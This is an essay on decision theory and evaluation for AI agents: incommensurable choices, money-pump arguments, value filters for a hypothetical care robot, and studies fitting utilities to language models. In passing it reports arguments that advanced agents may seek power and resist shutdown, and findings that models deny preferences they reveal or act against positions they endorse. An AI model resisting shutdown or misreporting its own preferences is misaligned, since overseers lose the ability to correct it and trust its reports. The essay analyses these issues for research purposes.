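Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the usual test for telling incommensurable options from tied ones. An agent has no preference between two options, A and B, and A is then improved slightly to make A+. If A and B were tied, the agent would have to prefer A+ to B. If it still has no preference between A+ and B, the original options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

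Suppose the robot can raise the phone call's privacy rating from 1 to 1.5 by leaving out one detail. Under the equal-weight sum, the call now scores 5.5 and wins, so the original result was a tie. Dominance still doesn't rank the improved call against the closed case, so under that rule the original result was a gap.

Treating every gap as a tie would be inconsistent. The example of the robot's written note showed this, and the essay *Why Not Subagents?* shows it with pizza toppings.

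The test can mislead if the improvement is too small to notice, like one more grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. It can also mislead if the chooser lacks information. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. The student might hesitate because he couldn't predict how useful he would be as a soldier. Wang counts the choice as hard only if it would stay hard with full information, but acknowledges that a minority of philosophers think ignorance explains every case.

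Philosophers also disagree about what a gap is. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Johan Gustafsson considers someone who cannot rank a career as a clarinettist against one in law. Her preferences may be incomplete, or it may be indeterminate what she prefers. Ruth Chang holds that such options can stand in a distinct relation, which she calls parity. On Wang's account, options are on a par when the values behind them are in the same neighbourhood but have no precise exchange rate. Chang thinks that picking arbitrarily between such options is never intrinsically permissible. Wang disagrees, at least about small matters such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. Chang's view is more persuasive for a missed dose, since the patient could reasonably object to a coin toss.

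### The money pump against gaps

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson argues that rational preferences must be complete because an agent with gaps in its preferences can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. His argument uses "sourings", versions of an option that are worse in some way and better in none.

Suppose the robot ranks plans by dominance and has scheduled an immediate call to the family. A scheduling program can offer it four other plans.

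| Plan | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Call now | 1 | 4 |
| Call in an hour | 1 | 3 |
| Call tonight | 1 | 2 |
| Close the case | 4 | 1 |
| Close the case and tell all the staff | 3 | 1 |

Earlier calls are better than later ones, and closing the case quietly is better than closing it and telling all the staff. No call is ranked against either way of closing the case.

The simplest pump has two trades:

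1. The program offers to swap the immediate call for closing the case. The plans are unranked, so the robot may accept.
2. The program then offers to swap closing the case for a call in an hour. These plans are unranked too, so the robot may accept again.

If the robot accepts both trades, it makes the call an hour late, when it could have called immediately by refusing both. But it doesn't have to accept the second trade. If it refuses that one, it has only swapped one plan for another that it considers no worse.

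Gustafsson argues that the robot's mistake must be accepting the first trade. By the second trade, the immediate call is no longer available, so he thinks it should not affect the decision. The robot has no preference between the two remaining plans, so accepting the second trade can't be irrational. He also argues that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so accepting the first trade is a mistake even if the robot refuses the second. On his view, a rational agent should refuse any trade that may leave it worse off and can't leave it better off.

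This caution makes it possible to force a loss. The robot again starts with the immediate call and receives up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Call in an hour.
2. Call tonight.
3. Close the case.
4. Close the case and tell all the staff.

If it refuses all four, it keeps the immediate call. The robot works out what to do by starting from the end:

- At offer 4, it has no preference between telling all the staff and calling now, so it might do either.
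- At offer 3, refusing might therefore end with the staff knowing, which is worse than closing the case quietly. Refusing can't lead to anything the robot prefers to closing quietly, so it would accept.
- At offer 2, the choice is in effect between calling tonight and closing the case, so it might do either.
- At offer 1, refusing might therefore lead to a call tonight, which is worse than a call in an hour, and can't lead to anything it prefers. It accepts.

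The robot delays the call by an hour, although it could have refused every offer and called immediately. Gustafsson thinks that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. He doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a series of offers. Completeness requires only that an agent have a method that would rank any two options it compared. The agent needn't store a ranking of every pair, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum.

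### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the argument that advanced artificial agents will act as if they maximised expected utility, because otherwise they would pursue plans that leave them needlessly worse off. According to the argument, acting this way would make them likely to seek power and resist shutdown. Thornley denies that any theorem shows agents must act this way to avoid such plans, and suggests a policy by which an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid them. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down.

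This policy defeats both pumps. In the two-trade version, a robot that has traded the immediate call for closing the case must then refuse a call in an hour. In the longer version, a robot that refuses to close the case quietly can't later tell all the staff, and one that refuses a call in an hour can't later accept a call tonight. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to an immediate call or a quietly closed case. The robot prefers the immediate call to a call in an hour and ranks the closed case neither above nor below it, so it should refuse.

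Thornley's policy rejects Gustafsson's assumption that options the agent can no longer have are irrelevant to its choice. The policy is open to dispute as an account of ideal rationality, but a designer can build a machine to follow it by having the machine store the options it has refused. The money pump therefore doesn't show that a machine must have complete preferences, although a machine with incomplete preferences needs some protection, such as a memory of its refusals.

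In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen develops a related rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent chooses among the available plans that are acceptable at the time. He distinguishes three kinds of safety. An unexploitable agent can't be forced into a sure loss by its own preferences. An invulnerable agent avoids sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In the two-trade pump, a robot without memory is unexploitable because it may refuse the second trade, but since it may also accept, it is not invulnerable.

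Under such rules, once the robot has given up the immediate call, it always chooses closing the case over a call in an hour, as if it preferred closing. Over a long series of offers, its refusals can remove more and more of its gaps. Critics call this "trammelling". A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that Petersen's rule only moves all the trammelling to the start. Trammelling matters if the designer wanted the gap to remain, for instance so that a nurse could decide between the options. Thornley similarly hopes to use gaps to keep agents from resisting shutdown.

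The policy can also leave the robot with no permitted option. Suppose the robot gives up the immediate call to close the case, and then the records system fails. It can now call only in an hour or tonight, and both are worse than the call it turned down, so the policy, taken literally, forbids both. Petersen's definition of invulnerability suggests a repair, because it covers only losses that the agent could foresee. If the robot couldn't have foreseen the failure, the designer should let it ignore the earlier refusal and call in an hour.

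Gaps in an agent's preferences cause a further problem under risk. Francis and Gustafsson discuss two reasonable-sounding principles in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. Statewise Maximality permits an agent not to disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to end in an outcome the agent disprefers. These principles can conflict when a coin decides the outcome, as in the case of the robot's plans.

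| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Call now | Close the case |
| Gamble 2 | Close the case and tell all the staff | Call in an hour |

Gamble 1 offers an even chance of the better call and the better way to close the case, so Stochastic Dominance requires the robot to prefer it. But the two outcomes are unranked whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Statewise Maximality does not require that preference. Stochastic Dominance is the better rule for a robot that will face many such cases, because over time gamble 1 would lead to earlier calls and more discreet records.

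### Recognising and resolving a hard choice

Wang argues that AI agents built to optimise can't recognise a hard choice. Some combine their objectives into a single score. A self-driving car may choose its path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers set using test scenarios. A single score ranks or ties every pair of options, so it can't leave a gap. Other agents use Pareto optimisation, which finds every option that no other option dominates. This leaves too many gaps. The choice between preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake would count as a gap, because the cake is better for pleasure. The method also can't distinguish a gap from a tie. Three apples and four oranges neither dominate nor are dominated by one apple and seven oranges, whether the buyer is indifferent between the two bundles or can't compare them.

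Wang describes three consequences:

- Blockage: designers can't align an agent with several values if no exact set of weights is correct.
- Untrustworthiness: people may distrust an agent that never finds any choice hard.
- Unreliability: choices are poor evidence of values, because someone who chose Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it by deliberating.

Wang says that all current AI agents have this limitation, but the argument is weaker for language models, which can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that they are only playing the part of a decision-maker, even when they take actions. But a user who has a model book his holiday has still delegated a choice to it, however the model works inside. Wang also gives a more modest reply that is easier to accept, that no study has shown that language models can tell incommensurable options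 from equal ones.

Wang's proposed solution is an ensemble of scoring models that each weight the objectives slightly differently. The agent has a preference only if all the models give the same ranking. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing incommensurable options to a jury whose members hold different but equally permissible rankings. Wang has not built or tested the ensemble, but three models are enough to show how it would work for the care robot.

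| Weight on safety | Phone the family | Close the case | Close the case if the dose was only a vitamin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

For an ordinary missed dose, the models rank the two options differently, even if the call's privacy rating rises to 1.5, so the robot has found a hard choice that passes the small-improvement test. If the missed dose was a vitamin, closing the case rates 3 for safety, and all three models rank it higher. Dominance would still leave the two options unranked, so the ensemble does better here.

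The designer still has to choose the range of weights, and that range determines which choices are hard. If the weights on safety ran from 0.55 to 0.65, all the models would favour the phone call. Also, because every model in the ensemble is a weighted sum, none can rank the reminder first when the loudspeaker works. The designer would have to include models of another kind to allow for that compromise.

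An agent can recognise a hard choice without resolving it. It resolves one, in Wang's sense, when it forms a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options. A coin toss selects an option but leaves the agent with no preference. If, after long thought, Sartre's student decided to fight, he would also have changed the kind of person he was. Wang says that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in this way. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only under learning rules that people designed to serve human purposes.

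An agent that can change its objectives may change them in ways its designers would oppose, and people would find its decisions harder to explain. Perhaps people should make some trade-offs between values themselves, even if machines could make them. A small change made for one case could also affect later ones. If the care robot settled one patient's case by permanently giving more weight to safety, it might disclose the next patient's details as well.

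Wang sees accountability as one possible benefit. A random pick weakens the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which makes it harder to hold the agent responsible. But this matters only if AI agents can be responsible for their choices at all, and Wang notes that most philosophers seem to doubt that they can. Wang does not settle whether anyone should build such agents. For the care robot, the risks clearly outweigh the benefit, because the clinic can be accountable for a rule it wrote.

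### Repairs for the care robot

The designer could lower a required level. If she lowers the one for privacy to 1, the phone call passes, and if she lowers the one for safety to 1, the closed case passes. She would still have to choose between privacy and safety to decide which level to lower. The change would also remain in effect after the emergency unless she limited it to this case. With the required privacy level at 1, the phone call would still pass even after someone repaired the loudspeaker and the robot could give the reminder again.

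Ranking the failures avoids this side effect, because the levels stay at 2 and the robot uses the ranking only when no option passes. If the designer ranked a safety failure as worse than a privacy failure, the robot would phone the family. Once the loudspeaker worked again, the phone call would fail the filter as before. The filter was supposed to spare the designer from comparing privacy with safety, and she would still have to do so, though only for emergencies. Measuring how far each option falls short would not avoid the comparison, because both miss by one step. The robot should also report that it acted below a required level, or the staff would lose the warning that the empty set gave them.

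In *Tipping the Scales*, Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues (2025) combine a filter with proportional balancing of values. The group includes Zurek and Wyner, who had presented the value filter as a method that needs no comparisons. The paper's example is based on a 2016 ban on heating with coal and wood in the Polish city of Kraków, which the regional parliament passed because of severe smog. Opponents said the ban violated property rights and equal protection, but the courts upheld it. The paper compares the ban with two alternatives, using invented numbers.

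| | Property | Equality | Health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required level | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| No limits | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ban | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Compulsory filters on stoves | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Having no limits fails on health and the environment. For each remaining option, the model takes its surplus on every value, which is the amount by which it exceeds the required level, and calculates

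score = average of log₁₀(surplus + 0.01)

The logarithm makes a small gain count for more when a value is near its minimum than when it is far above it. Someone who moves from a flat of 50 square metres to one of 70 gains more comfort than someone who moves from 220 to 240. The ban scores −0.73 and the filters score −1.08, so the ban wins. (The paper gives lower scores because it divides by three instead of four, but the ranking is the same.)

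The ban would also win on a simple average of the surpluses, so this example doesn't show what the logarithm adds. The logarithm would change the result if one option had surpluses of 0.4 and 0 and another had 0.15 on both values. The uneven option would have the higher simple average, but the even one would have the higher score. The formula adds 0.01 because zero has no logarithm, and the size of this addition has a large effect. An option that only just meets a required level scores −2 on that value, but would score −3 if the formula added 0.001 instead.

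If the care robot's loudspeaker worked and the robot required a level of only 1 on each value, all three options would pass. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reminder would score −0.46 and the other two −1.00, so the robot would choose the reminder as a compromise. But the model defines a surplus only for options that meet every required level, so it doesn't determine a choice when the acceptable set is empty.

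Another repair is to commit to a plan in advance. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, DesRoches discusses Joe, who cares about his health but knows that the cake in a cafeteria will tempt him. If he is myopic, he takes whatever seems best at the time and eats the cake. If he is sophisticated, he predicts the temptation and drinks a litre of water beforehand to reduce his craving, though the water makes him uncomfortable. If he is resolute, he chooses an acceptable plan before he goes in and keeps to it, so he eats the fruit without needing the water.

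The cautious robot in the longer money pump resembles the sophisticated Joe, because it accepts a small loss to protect itself from its later choices. A resolute robot would decide at the start to call immediately and refuse all four offers. But Joe's commitment to health determines which plans are acceptable to him. The robot with a broken loudspeaker has no acceptable plan except waiting, so someone must first decide what it should commit to. The robot also needs to know when to abandon the plan, for instance if the patient says his family must not find out.

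Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person. Wang objects that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which may face many hard choices on one journey and has no time to wait. People can sometimes decide in advance instead. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States, balancing deaths, travel distance and fairness between regions. They identified the policies that no other policy dominated and left the choice among those to policymakers. Once someone has chosen a policy, a computer can rank the patients for each liver without further human input.

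After a missed dose, there is usually enough time to ask a person, and the robot can do so whenever the acceptable set is empty. But if the robot could only wait for an answer, the patient would go without help when nobody replied. The clinic could instead have the robot call a nurse, and decide beforehand how long it should wait and which failure it should then accept. The robot could close the case at the end of the day for a vitamin, but for insulin it might phone the family after ten minutes.

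## What tests of an agent's values can show

The care robot's designer can read its required levels in its program. An evaluator deciding whether a language model could do the same job has to infer the model's values from how it handles test cases, because no programmer wrote the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Most evaluators record which option a model picks, while a few record which features of the case it identifies.

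### Fitting a utility function to a model's picks

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The study covered 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, all released by the end of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

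A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. In most experiments, the team therefore asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. It then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². Whichever outcome gets the higher draw wins, so

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

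where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose phoning the family has a mean of 1, closing the case has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the agent should phone in about 84% of trials. If both variances were 2, it would give Φ(0.5), or 69%.

A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the team's program tested only some of them, favouring pairs with similar estimated utilities and outcomes it had rarely compared. The fit is tested by checking whether the utilities predict picks on pairs the program left out.

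The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities barely changed when the team translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or placed them after long stretches of code.

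The most widely applicable result concerns exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to each good. Setting two curves equal shows how much of one good is worth a given amount of the other. GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly, which is a good reason to record choices as well as statements. The figure describes a 2024 model, and its successors may not share the preference.

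However, this answer format makes some results ambiguous. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which the team interprets as indifference. The averaging did improve the fit, but two incomparable options would also produce a 50–50 split. So would two options that both fail a value filter, because the model isn't allowed to answer "neither". The small-improvement test could separate a tie from the other two cases, but only a format that allows refusal could reveal the filter directly.

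### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a single ordering plus noise describes language models' preferences. They tested seven open-weight models, including GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B, on four kinds of comparison. One kind, a conflict of values from the Moral Machine experiment, required the model to choose which of two people a runaway car would hit. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

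The researchers' statistical test detects more than cycles. If a model picks A over B in 98% of trials and B over C in 63%, it should pick A over C in at least 98%. Any single ordering with the same kind of noise on every item meets this condition. The models violated it far more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

This does not refute the utilities in the 2025 study, because Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 0 and −1 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The Thurstonian formula then predicts 98% for A over B, 63% for B over C and 84% for A over C, so predictions from a single set of utilities can fail the test. A cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's answers is stronger evidence against such utilities, because the formula always gives the outcome with the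 higher mean more than a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever the variances, and so the majority picks it predicts cannot form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model switches between several orderings, each consistent in itself. Three orderings of the care robot's options, each governing a third of the trials, show how this could happen:

- phone ≻ remind ≻ close
- remind ≻ close ≻ phone
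- close ≻ phone ≻ remind

The robot would pick phoning over reminding, reminding over closing, and closing over phoning, each in two thirds of trials. An evaluator who saw only these proportions would call the robot incoherent, although it followed a transitive ordering in every trial.

A mixture of orderings often predicted new picks better than a single ordering did. The effective number of orderings is exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the share of picks that ordering k governs. It equals 1 if one ordering governs every pick and 2 if two orderings each govern half.

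| Model | Moral Machine | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Chawla and colleagues conclude that language models reflect plural preferences. The second column is a reason for caution, because which of two cities has more people is a question of fact, and OLMo's five orderings of cities can hardly be five systems of value. They are more likely to be different ways of guessing, and some of the moral orderings may be too. The fitting method also becomes less reliable at about five orderings. The finding still matters to users, because a model that switches between orderings gives each of them one confident answer, whereas Wang's proposed ensemble would compare several rankings and report a hard choice when they disagreed.

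Inconsistency also appears when an evaluator changes the type of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests six models that turn a person's description of what she wants into dollar amounts. If a model values one hotel offer at $30 more than another, it should also give $30 as the price change that would make the guest indifferent between them. Across flights, apartments and hotels, the models persistently gave different answers to the two types of question. A good fit to a model's answers to one type of question is therefore weak evidence of a stable utility that also governs its answers to other types.

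### Whether the fitted preferences affect behaviour

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated the Thurstonian fit, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out picks on average.

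Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three language models compared an entry written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome, without seeing the promises. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the panel could tell better work from worse.

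| Entry written with | Compared with | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| The role of a "world-class" writer or translator | The role of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model or affect what it does in other contexts. The conclusion about motivation is well supported for these seven models and this kind of work. The conclusion about other contexts needs more evidence, because a value can govern which action an agent takes without making it write better essays. For example, a nurse who refuses to disclose a patient's records may not write a better report when doing so would benefit a privacy charity.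 Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models gave donation advice and refused requests in line with their preferences, but that these preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance.

The last row of the table bears on the dispute between orderings and filters. A harmful cause made the work worse, while whether an outcome ranked high or low had no effect. An agent that rejects some consequences and doesn't compare the rest would behave this way. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the poorer work may be a milder form of the refusals the models learned in training.

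*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another check, which compares the preferences a model shows in fifteen economic choice tasks with those inferred from its play in strategic games. The check allows for mistakes by using a Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × utility). The agent picks at random when β is zero and almost always picks the highest-utility option when β is large.

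### Measuring what a model notices

All these experiments tell the model what its options are and what would follow from each. But a care robot on a busy ward would have to work out which facts matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of moral reasoning leave out this step, because the case writers have already removed the irrelevant details and marked the relevant ones with words such as "steal" and "lie".

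Six models and a group of ordinary people had five tasks for each case: list its morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each matters, reach a judgement and say what further information would help. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier studies. The second used 12 new cases with less morally loaded wording and with irrelevant details mixed in among the relevant features. The scores below are for listing the features. A positive score means that raters preferred the model's answers to the human ones.

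| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The scores are log-odds, so a score of s means that raters would prefer the model's answer to the human one in 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) of comparisons. GPT-4o's 0.33 corresponds to 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's −0.35 to 41%. Kilov and colleagues call the change a "striking reversal", which is fair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, but the differences are moderate and half of the models did no worse than people on the new cases. The human answers also had an advantage because the researchers used the best of several for each case. Differences in style may have affected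 the scores too, since they measure which answer raters liked better. Twelve professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the raters did not prefer their answers to those of ordinary people.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reach a more optimistic result using a method that needs no raters. They asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat logs and asked again. A model that tracks what is morally relevant should give much the same list both times. To measure how similar the lists were, the researchers used a separate program to turn each feature into numbers that represent its meaning. The additions often changed the length of a list, but average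 similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

This does not show that newer models have overcome the weakness found in 2025. The earlier study compared models with people, while the later one compares each model with itself, so a model that overlooks the same feature every time would score well. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also score perfectly by giving a generic list that fits any case. They add that success at listing features in a text does not establish moral competence in practice.

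Averaging can also hide a missing fact. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case. When the case is noisy, nine of them still have close matches, each scoring 0.88, but the tenth, "the patient is allergic to this medicine", disappears, and the nearest remaining feature scores only 0.40. The average is still 0.83. A test for a care robot should therefore also report the worst match for each case, since one missing fact can harm someone.

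### Preferences as products of reasons

Researchers who study what a model notices often hold that preferences should not be treated as basic. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue this about people in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences and that a utility function can represent what they value. Tan and colleagues say that people instead construct their preferences from reasons and values. For example, someone deciding whether to take a job asks whether it would be honest work or fair to her family, and forms a preference from the answers. She may also have no settled way to weigh honesty against family, in which case her choice doesn't show how much of one she would trade for the other.

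If that is right, a system that copies her preferences will go wrong when the reasons behind them no longer apply. Tan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For the care robot, this would mean asking what a good care assistant does with medical details, rather than averaging patients' choices.

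Much of the evidence that people construct preferences comes from psychology. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the two figures carried the same information. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. A question can therefore partly create the preference it is supposed to measure. The six language models' dollar judgements varied similarly with the type of question, but that doesn't show that the models have reasons from which to construct preferences.

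Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose replacing preference orderings with "thick models of value". In philosophy, a thick concept such as "cruel" both describes and judges an act, while a thin one such as "bad" only judges it. Unlike a bare ordering, a thick model should be able to distinguish values from cravings and fads, represent norms that a group shares, and carry the justification for a value into new situations. For example, it could record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. *Full-Stack Alignment* also criticises lists of principles in plain language, because a language model is left to work out what the words require.

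One example of a thick model treats values as policies of attention, an idea from Edelman's *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021). A person who makes a witty remark at work chose it over other remarks, but she had already chosen to look out for witty things to say. Edelman thinks the earlier choice reveals more about her. To check whether someone really looks for opportunities to be open with friends, an interviewer can ask which ones she noticed recently, including those she let pass. The interviewer can also ask whether she would let a clone do the task for her. A driver who watches the road only to avoid a crash would gladly let a clone do it, but someone who thinks honesty is part of friendship would want to be honest herself.

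These ideas resemble a value filter because both concern what an agent considers before it compares options. They are much less developed than utility fitting. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

An advantage of preference data is that evaluators can use it now. Edelman grants that choices are simple to collect, apply to almost any subject, give detailed information and show what people do when they can't have everything. He admits that his interviews demand more introspection and are much harder to verify. Researchers can also use a list of pairs to compare 23 models on one scale without a theory of their motives, and others can easily reuse the method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for example, applies the same Thurstonian fit to all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios about education.

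Edelman and colleagues answer that the method is less neutral than it looks. Nobody can ask about every possible pair, and an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent has integrity must already understand integrity well enough to ask about keeping promises under pressure. Only the person who writes the list of questions needs that understanding, though. Others can administer and score it without sharing the writer's theory, which is an advantage over an interview. Tests of attention also need such judgements, because someone has to decide which details of a case are irrelevant. Preference data is therefore a sensible first check, especially for finding differences between models or versions of a model, but it is a poor basis for predicting what an agent will do when the reasons change.

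### Three tests for the care robot

Suppose an evaluator knows how the care robot usually rates each option for privacy and safety (2 and 2 for the reminder, 1 and 4 for the phone call, 4 and 1 for the closed case) but not which rule it uses.

His first test raises the safety of the phone call while keeping its privacy at 1, which is below the level that a robot with a filter might require. He gives the robot only two options, the reminder and the call. In one version the patient's daughter lives an hour away, in the next she lives across the street, and in the last she is also a doctor. He shouldn't raise the stakes by replacing a vitamin with insulin, because the call would reveal that the patient has diabetes, which would change privacy as well as safety.

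A robot that adds up weighted ratings will phone if the call's safety rating is high enough. With weights of 0.2 on safety and 0.8 on privacy, the reminder, rated 2 on both, scores 2. The call, rated 1 on privacy, scores 0.8 + 0.2 × safety, so the robot switches to it once its safety rating passes 6 on an extended scale. A robot that requires at least 2 on privacy never switches. An evaluator who sees the robot switch can therefore rule out a fixed filter at that level, but can't infer a filter from a failure to switch, since a robot with weights of 0.1 on safety and 0.9 on privacy would switch only above 11.

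In the second test, the evaluator removes the reminder from the menu, returns the call's safety rating to 4 and lets the robot answer "neither is acceptable". He then repeats the question with a slightly more discreet call, rated 1.5 for privacy. Together, the two tests distinguish five rules.

| Rule | Remind or phone, as the call becomes safer | Phone or close | Phone more discreetly or close |
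|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requiring 2 on both values | Always reminds | Neither | Neither |
| Highest minimum rating | Always reminds | Tie | Phones |
| Weighted sum, 0.2 on safety | Switches to phoning | Closes | Closes |
| Privacy first | Always reminds | Closes | Closes |
| Safety first | Always phones | Phones | Phones |

If the robot had to answer "A" or "B", the first two rules could both produce a 50–50 split in the third column. Allowing it to refuse distinguishes them. An ordering can reproduce the behavior of any fixed filter, and it could reproduce the top row by ranking refusal above both options. The test therefore shows how the robot treats its minimums, but not what its program contains.

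In the third test, the evaluator adds a relevant fact and checks whether the robot uses it in its reasoning. He restores all three options and writes, among details about the curtains and the lunch menu, that the surgeon told the patient to skip tonight's dose before an operation. A reminder could now do harm, and closing the case is safe. The robot lists what matters in the case before it acts.

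| | Switches to closing the case | Still gives the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the surgeon's instruction | It probably used the fact | It noticed the fact but gave it too little weight, or its list had no influence on its action |
| Doesn't list it | The fact affected its action without appearing in its reasons | It probably missed the fact |

The right-hand column is the reason for running this test. The robot's picks alone would show the same mistake in both rows, but each row calls for a different repair. A robot that misses the instruction needs to get better at finding relevant facts, and one that lists it needs a better way of acting on what it finds. A second version, in which the surgeon insists that the patient must not skip the dose, would show whether the robot takes up reassuring facts more readily than alarming ones, which a filter on beliefs could cause.

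The robot's list, however, may not give the actual reasons for its choice. People misreport their reasons too, and a language model can write a plausible list whatever produced its choice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models often endorsed a position and then acted against it. Examining a model's internal activity helps only partly. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to predict a model's utilities from this activity, and the programs worked better on larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses that information when it acts.

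The evaluator should therefore rely mainly on how the robot's behavior changes when he adds the fact. He can run the scenario many times, including the surgeon's instruction in a random half of the runs and, in the other half, a nearly identical sentence that the surgeon says to the patient's roommate. If the robot closes the case much more often with the instruction, then the instruction affected its action, and this would be evidence even if the robot never gave a reason.
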